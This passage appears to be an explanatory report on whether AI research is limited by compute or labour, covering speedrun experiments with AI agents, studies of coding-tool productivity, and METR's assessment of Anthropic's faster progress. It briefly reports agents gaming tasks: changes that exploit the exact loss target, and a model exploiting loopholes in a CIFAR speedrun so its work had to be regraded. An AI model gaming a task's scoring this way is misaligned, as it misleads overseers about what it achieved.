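The measured speed-ups don't depend on that assumption, and they are small. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 came up with the maintainer's favourite, a rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, after timing the training steps. The maintainer would have rejected other changes that exploited the exact loss target, for example by freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

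### Why agents lead early and then fall behind

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a cheap robot in an orchard. The robot picks the low apples quickly but can't reach the high ones, while a human picks more slowly but can reach them all. The share of possible improvements still to be found is:

remaining = h × e^(−aH − bA) + (1 − h) × e^(−aH)

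H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, a and b are the rates at which each finds improvements, and h is the share within the agent's reach. Suppose the agent can reach half of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast as a human does for the same money (h = 0.5, a = 1, b = 10):

| Budget | Found by humans alone | Found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
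| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |

The agent's expenditure horizon here is 0.7. Running it longer or running a second copy adds almost nothing, because the remaining improvements are out of its reach. A better model raises h, which causes a one-time jump, and progress then returns to the human pace until the next model arrives. If AI research as a whole works like this, today's agents would be a poor substitute for more researchers, however many copies a lab ran. Frequent new models could still keep progress fast, and human discoveries may bring further improvements within the agents' reach.

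METR's results only partly fit the model. The weaker agents levelled off early, but the better ones kept improving, gaining a similar amount from each doubling of spending. That looks more like steeply diminishing returns than a fixed ceiling.

### Newer models reach further

Agents are improving quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that they struggled even to reproduce known records. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 newer and older models on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, compared with a best human result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Opus 4.8 closed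 39 percent, both in about three days.

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 more over roughly the next week, so its progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents' successful methods all resembled published ones, which the models may have learned in training, so the results probably overstate the agents' ability to invent.

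Prime Intellect had tested for novelty more directly in May, in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents carried out about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. One of them lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 by combining and tuning ideas from human contestants. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on its starting point. Owen and Bye found a similar weakness when they asked agents to match a technique from a paper they had not seen.

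The same pattern appears in a related contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record, but Fable cut the time by 7.6 percent with a method that shrinks the images. The apple-picking model predicts this kind of jump when a better AI model arrives. Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, so people had to regrade much of its work.

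### Were chips still the limit?

Although a single training run costs little, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, compared with about 7 percent of the human contributors' costs. On its face, this supports the science account. By the reasoning Whitfill and Wu applied to lab budgets, compute and labour are complements if compute's share of the cost rises when labour gets cheaper.

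That reasoning assumes that whoever does the research keeps costs down, but the agents had little reason to, because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips. METR attributes the high share to this inefficient setup. It also expects that cheaper experiments would hardly have improved the agents' best speed-up. The agents ran plenty of experiments, but many only tried slightly different settings. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely by changing the same few numbers.

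Prime Intellect's August runs give better evidence that judgement matters when compute is fixed. The models ranked almost the same when the company compared them after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal time. Most models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped them after one unlucky run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against a method. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests and removed changes that had stopped helping. They also returned to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, and one such retest saved Fable 31 steps. This modest kind of research taste got more out of each experiment. The comparison is noisy, though, because two runs of the same model typically finished about 40 steps apart after equal numbers of experiments.

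### From small models to large ones

The two accounts differ on whether the speedrun's gains carry over to large models. The Muon optimiser is the best example of a method that carried over.

After each batch of text, Muon adjusts the proposed change to each matrix of the model's parameters so that it has about the same strength in every direction. This keeps a few strong directions from dominating. The adjustment is approximate and uses only matrix multiplications, which chips perform very fast. Jordan found that Muon used text about 1.5 times as efficiently as Adam, the standard optimiser, and added less than 2 percent to the running time. Muon cut the speedrun record by 21 percent in October 2024.

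Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters) and GLM-4.5 (355 billion). Jordan and his collaborators had worked out many of its details on tiny image classifiers, after reading a draft of a theoretical paper. So a good idea and experiments that needed very little compute produced a method that well-funded labs wanted, which shouldn't happen if the strict version of the science account is right. Muon's adoption doesn't show how much of the original saving remained at that size, and the labs still had to use compute to find out whether it worked.

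Other gains from the speedrun carried over at least to medium-sized models. When Jordan used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cost 2.5 times less than the baseline. On the small model, the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, so most of the gain remained at twelve times the size. Many improvements in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project to train a model as good as the original GPT-2 for about $73, also came from the speedrun.

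Some improvements found on small models don't carry over to larger ones. Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the scores it uses to predict the next token. In nanochat, a batch size tuned on a small model was wrong for a larger one, and according to the documentation on Mintlify, doubling it was the main change behind a 5 percent speed-up. The speedrun's maintainer also thought the agents' changes would be "less useful for helping out on other models" than typical human ones.

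The contest also misses methods that help only at scale, because contestants get no credit for a change that slows down a small model. Its results therefore can't show how much of frontier progress could come from small experiments.

The speedrun does show that labour keeps producing gains when tests are cheap. Whether that holds at the frontier depends on how small a useful test can be. Running each of the 30 ideas behind Paired Head Attention eight times would cost about $140 at the speedrun's scale, compared with about $4,200 for the contributor's 28 hours of work. If each idea instead needed a test with 1 percent of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run, the 30 tests would cost about $48 million at DeepSeek-V3's prices, and a 3.1 percent gain would save only $5 million on a run of that size. Free labour would barely change this calculation. The search would be worthwhile only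 if a lab could reuse the method in many runs, or if much smaller tests could rule out most of the failures.

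## Measured speedups from AI coding tools

Experiments were cheap relative to labour in the speedrun. At frontier labs they are expensive, while AI tools are making at least one kind of labour, programming, much cheaper. Estimates of these tools' effect range from a slowdown to a 45-fold increase in code.

None of these figures by itself can favour either account, because uplift measures a change in cognitive labour, not in progress. Researchers who get four times as much done may improve a lab's models much faster, or hardly any faster if they have to wait for chips to run the extra experiments. A large uplift that barely sped up progress would favour the science account.

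The CES formula shows how large an uplift has to be for this test to work. The table is based on three assumptions: compute is fixed, the two inputs have equal weights, and the uplift applies to all research labour, including the choice of experiments.

| Uplift in all research labour | Research output at σ = 0.7 | Research output at σ = 1 | Research output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
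| 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 45 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 15 |

METR's second randomised trial found an uplift of roughly 1.2 for one group of developers. Researchers at Anthropic estimated about 4 in a poll. The last row's figure, 45, is the growth in code per engineer at Anthropic since 2024. The three values of σ give clearly different outputs only in that row, and the amount of code written doesn't measure labour.

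Things other than a chip shortage could also hold progress back after a large coding speedup. Research taste may still be scarce, or people may be unable to check AI-written code as fast as it arrives. Better AI could ease either problem without more chips.

### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of AI coding tools. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They defined the tasks before the toss, so splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code couldn't make AI look better. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or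 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code that the programmers already knew well. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' estimates and the measured result is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence on speedups is people's own estimates.

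In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it published the results in a February update (METR 2026). The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

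METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take ten hours each by hand but one hour each with AI. AI halves the total work, from 36 hours to 18. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial will show no speedup.

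METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. METR is redesigning the study, perhaps as a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay.

Earlier trials found gains but used weaker tools. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with an AI assistant, and less experienced developers gained more. METR noted in May 2026 that most of the relevant experimental data, apart from its own two trials, came from 2024 or earlier, so there is little randomised evidence on the agents that labs used in 2026.

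### Company records from 2026

Company records cover newer tools and many more people, but the developers chose whether and how much to use AI. Most studies of these records count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the shared code.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that Microsoft engineers who started using command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. These agents can edit files and run commands with little supervision. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24 percent is only the additional gain, not the full effect of AI.

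*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but not all of that increase can be credited to AI. The paper estimates a 1.46-fold gain by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. That estimate may be too low, because it would leave out gains from a better model that reached the whole company at once.

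The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 percent in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's 2025 study, where developers worked on old and very large projects. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but very productive developers may simply use AI more.

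The added labour also required compute. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold, though $856 a month is small compared with a developer's pay.

### Benchmarks with fixed budgets

Most of the code in these studies was unrelated to AI research. Benchmarks for machine-learning engineering more closely resemble that research, but they fix in advance how much time and compute each participant gets.

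RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same open-ended research tasks on the same hardware. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. METR notes a similar pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch.

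Newer tests still give agents a fixed budget of hardware and time. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) follows the standard setting for PaperBench and for MLE-Bench Lite, a set of competition-style tasks, with one H20 chip and 24 hours per task. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varied the time limit for an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent's scores rose steadily with more time. Its scores after the same number of hours also depended on how much time it had been told it would have, which suggests that it adjusted how widely it explored to fit the time limit.

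These benchmarks can therefore show who makes better use of one chip in one day, but not whether a lab with a thousand such agents would run out of chips.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar test, in which it has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Data Science Dojo quotes a speed-up of almost 70-fold for a later model, Mythos 5.

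These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found most of the easy improvements, METR's best agent gained about 1.5 percent. A lab's main training code is probably closer to the speedrun's code, because its engineers have strong reasons to optimise it.

Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The science account predicts this kind of failure,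 but this is only one project.

Agents have made less progress in research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 still judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Because current tools help with some parts of research more than others, they probably increase research output by less than the table at the start of this section implies for the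 same headline figure.

### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their gains.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3-fold a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5-fold a year later.

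Speed can rise much more than value because people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and does everything else at the old speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks, but the researcher would probably never have built the website. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's polls judge their gains by the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers. The polls' fourfold median is closer to METR's figure for speed than to its figures for value.

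METR's survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains of any group.

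Estimates based on records of people's work with agents are also high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the tasks seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, because people choose to use agents on tasks where agents save the most time.

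### Forty-five times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's October securities filing put average daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

The two figures imply that code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but they may not count the same thing. The first covers code merged into Anthropic's codebase, while the second covers "contributions". Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define that term or specify how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic has elsewhere distinguished between code merged into production and a broader count that includes scripts and experimental code. If the filing uses the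 broader count, part of the jump comes from the change of measure.

Even a consistent count of code would overstate research output. AI-written code can be longer than human code for the same job, and much of a company's code runs its products, not its research. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no company would have assigned someone to it for that long. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

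More importantly, writing code is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week programming and AI makes the programming 45 times as fast. A week's work then takes 51 percent of a week, so the researcher gets slightly less than twice as much done. Even if programming took no time, the gain would be only twofold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

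### From writing code to checking it

Code review is one part of the work that hasn't kept up. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem. Its number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. To keep up, the company made human review less common and less thorough, and left much of the work to AI.

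| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

It isn't clear how much quality suffered. The company didn't have to undo more changes than before, but that is a coarse measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. The developers' individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

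When AI speeds up coding but not overall output, the cause may be a backlog in code review. Review is cognitive labour, and AI can take over more of it, so such a backlog isn't necessarily evidence for the science account. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Code review probably slows products more than research, since a lab can throw away an experiment's code once it has the result. Once that code takes little effort to write, researchers still have to choose which experiments to run, get chips for them and interpret the results. Anthropic describes choosing experiments as the next question for its staff, and notes that running them still uses compute even when it takes almost no human time. It also reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas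 and projects than the company can pursue. The shortage could be of chips, people or judgement about which ideas to drop.

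## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 and the dispute over its cause

If AI has multiplied the cognitive labour at a lab, the lab's models should improve faster, unless a shortage of compute for experiments prevents it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating this and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Karthik Tadepalli replied that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers much more compute, which would explain a large part of the acceleration.

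### How METR measured the pace

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

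Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the acceleration isn't real. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about messier work.

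One large jump can also look like faster growth. If a lab's models usually gain 15 points a year and one exceptionally good model adds another 15, progress doubles that year but may return to 15 points the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Mythos Preview and the old pace otherwise. Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit it, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, Anthropic's earlier figure, to 1.9.

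Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

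Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 to define a "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

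### The evidence that AI caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which fits Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 came from fairly small training runs. It also rules out the simplest sceptical explanation of the jump at Mythos Preview, that Anthropic just trained a much bigger model.

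Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public report, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the public report omits key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

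METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. A finding of fast progress suited both purposes, but that alone is no reason to think the finding is wrong.

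Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that AI led 26 percent of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate AI's contribution.

Even an accurate share would be hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude's 26 percent came on top of everything people would have done anyway, total work rose about 35 percent. But Claude also helps with projects that people lead, and it may lead some projects that people would not have thought worth the effort.

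AI-led projects can't explain the first months of the acceleration, because METR dates the faster pace from October 2025 and AI led almost none of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. AI may already have helped people with their own projects, however. METR also reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

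### How much labour it takes to double progress

Training compute also contributes to progress, so if its growth doesn't speed up, research on methods has to speed up by more than progress overall. Suppose that each year a lab's new methods made training ten times as efficient and its training compute tripled, which together were worth a thirtyfold increase in compute. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which is worth a 900-fold increase. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to provide a factor of 300. Efficiency then has to double 8.2 times in a year instead of 3.3, so research on methods has to go about 2.5 times as fast.

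Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for how much labour this takes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the formula:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas case of the CES formula, with σ equal to 1 and slightly more weight on labour than on compute. "Labour" here means how fast the whole staff works. A fourfold increase is as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking.

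With research compute fixed, doubling algorithmic progress takes about 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)). If research compute also doubles, it takes only twice the labour. "Fixed" here means on its earlier trend, because Anthropic's staff and compute were already growing before AI helped much, and that growth kept progress steady while ideas got harder to find. An input can explain the acceleration only if it rose above its earlier trend.

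Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, much as in the example above. Doubling overall progress therefore requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too, and the choice makes a big difference:

| Labour exponent | Labour needed with research compute on trend | With research compute at twice its trend | With research compute at 2.5 times its trend |
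|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 2.8× | 2.5× |
| 0.55 | 5.3× | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| 0.3 | 21× | 4.2× | 2.5× |

Greenblatt wrote the post because Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. By the formula, a true fourfold gain would make algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely and guessed that the true gain was about 1.55-fold, which implies overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the gain were fourfold, Greenblatt's median forecast for the time until coding is fully automated would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

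Anthropic believed at the time that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, so Anthropic was in effect assuming that research depends heavily on compute. Greenblatt estimated that a fivefold uplift would be enough, and the AI Futures Project's model gives about eightfold. If METR is right that progress has since doubled, and mainly because of AI, Anthropic's figure was probably much too high, because even its own staff don't report an uplift anywhere near 40-fold.

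Cotra says Anthropic staff informally report a labour uplift of about 12-fold. Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to check whether that is plausible. If labour and research compute matter equally, the required uplift is the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress, so accelerating progress 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift today is about tenfold, close to what the staff report.

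That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and staff estimates have a poor record. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Kwa (2026), also of METR, based an estimate on the amount of code instead. If each line is as useful as before, the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. By Greenblatt's formula, an exact doubling would speed up overall progress by about 30 percent, well short of METR's estimate.

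### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's research compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did grow faster. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments worth running, so each extra chip-hour becomes more valuable to the lab. If the lab can get more chip-hours at a constant cost, it should increase research compute in the same proportion as labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

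When labour and compute rise by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula assigns 55 percent of the proportional increase to labour and 45 percent to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, so AI labour accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute for 36 percent. The remaining 20 percent comes from the other factors METR had in mind.

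AI labour's share could be even smaller, at just over a quarter of the acceleration, if compute has the weight of about two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill give it. The labour exponent would have to be 0.8, well above what lab budgets suggest, for AI labour to account for 80 percent of the acceleration, with research compute rising in step and explaining the rest.

The most serious weakness in the argument is its assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic can't order unlimited chips at short notice, and taking chips away from customers costs it revenue. If compute gets more expensive as a lab uses more of it, the lab adds less, and AI labour accounts for more of the faster progress. In Greenblatt's formula, AI's share reaches 80 percent if every doubling of research compute makes the next chip-hour nearly two and a half times as expensive. Tadepalli finds such a steep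 rise unlikely, but a lab that has to choose between its researchers and its paying customers could well face one, at least for a few months.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what its researchers used. The public data doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI's Josh You found that compute spending grew fourfold a year, but that is an average since 2023, so it can't show whether growth sped up when AI began to help with research.

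Suppose research compute, like total compute, used to grow fourfold a year. To reach 2.5 times its trend within a year, it would have had to grow tenfold. If total compute kept growing fourfold, research would have had to go from, say, 20 percent of the total to 50 percent. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so serving its customers also took many more chips. A shift to research this large is possible, especially if Anthropic was using less compute for final training runs than people assumed, but it would be drastic, and a smaller one seems more likely. If research compute were 1.5 times its trend, doubling overall progress would still take about 3.8 times the labour under Greenblatt's formula, and AI labour would account for about 80 percent of the combined effect.

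Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. Suppose AI doubles a lab's research labour, the lab doubles its research compute in response, and algorithmic progress doubles. Without AI, the lab would have bought no extra chips and progress would not have sped up, so AI caused the whole acceleration. But if the lab had AI and could not get extra chips, progress would have sped up by only 46 percent. METR may have used the first comparison to arrive at 80 percent, in which case its estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's.

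Only the second comparison bears on whether AI research is compute-bound. It also matters for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow a lab much more if the lab needs extra chips to benefit from its AI researchers. Tadepalli considers this an argument for such limits.

### Why the result fits both accounts

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI research is more like a well-defined field such as mathematics than a job that needs all-round ability, such as running a business. This view is close to the software account. If AI labour alone doubled progress, the strict science account, in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra experiments, must be wrong.

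But the result would look much the same if labour and research compute had risen together. In the CES formula, raising both inputs 2.5-fold raises research output 2.5-fold, whatever the elasticity of substitution. An acceleration produced this way can't show whether labour can replace compute, because compute grew as fast as labour.

Even proof that research compute stayed on its trend would leave much of the question open. If the two inputs have equal weights, raising research output 2.5-fold through labour alone takes 4.7 times the labour when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2, 6.3 times when it is 1, and about 11.5 times when it is 0.7. The last figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Taken at face value, their reports fit a lab where labour replaces compute no more easily than it replaces machinery in a factory. If staff exaggerate and the true uplift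 is about fivefold, the same acceleration would suggest that labour replaces compute much more easily.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. That seems to count against the science account, but Anthropic may have enough compute for experiments because it keeps adding more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expected research to keep speeding up on the chips Anthropic already had or on those it planned to buy.

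The most useful figure Anthropic could publish to narrow down the cause is its monthly research compute since early 2024, excluding final training runs and customers' use. Tadepalli's explanation would fail if research compute stayed near its old trend while progress doubled. If research compute rose to two or three times the trend, much of the acceleration would have come from chips. Anthropic now publishes measurements of how it allocates compute, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check by METR of the split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

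Anthropic would have to report the compute that runs Claude as a researcher separately, or an increase in AI labour would look like an increase in research compute. The estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw would also help, because they would show, without relying on nearly saturated benchmarks, how much faster research on methods has become. Anthropic would also need a better measure of uplift than informal reports, one that covers the whole research job and not only the tasks for which people choose to use AI. With all three figures, an outsider could estimate σ from Anthropic's experience instead of assuming it.

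Further acceleration would be informative even without them. Linch expects that a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up could follow the doubling. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the fivefold ceiling on research output would keep overall progress below four times its speed before AI helped, as long as research compute stayed on its trend. If Anthropic reached a fourfold speed-up without a matching rise in research compute, labour would have to be a better substitute for compute than it is for factory machinery.

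## What AI researchers say holds them back

Outsiders can't see how much research compute Anthropic used, but since 2022 several groups have asked AI researchers what limits their work. The answers vary with how much compute the researchers already use and whether they were asked about their current work or an imagined future.

### What researchers wanted in 2022

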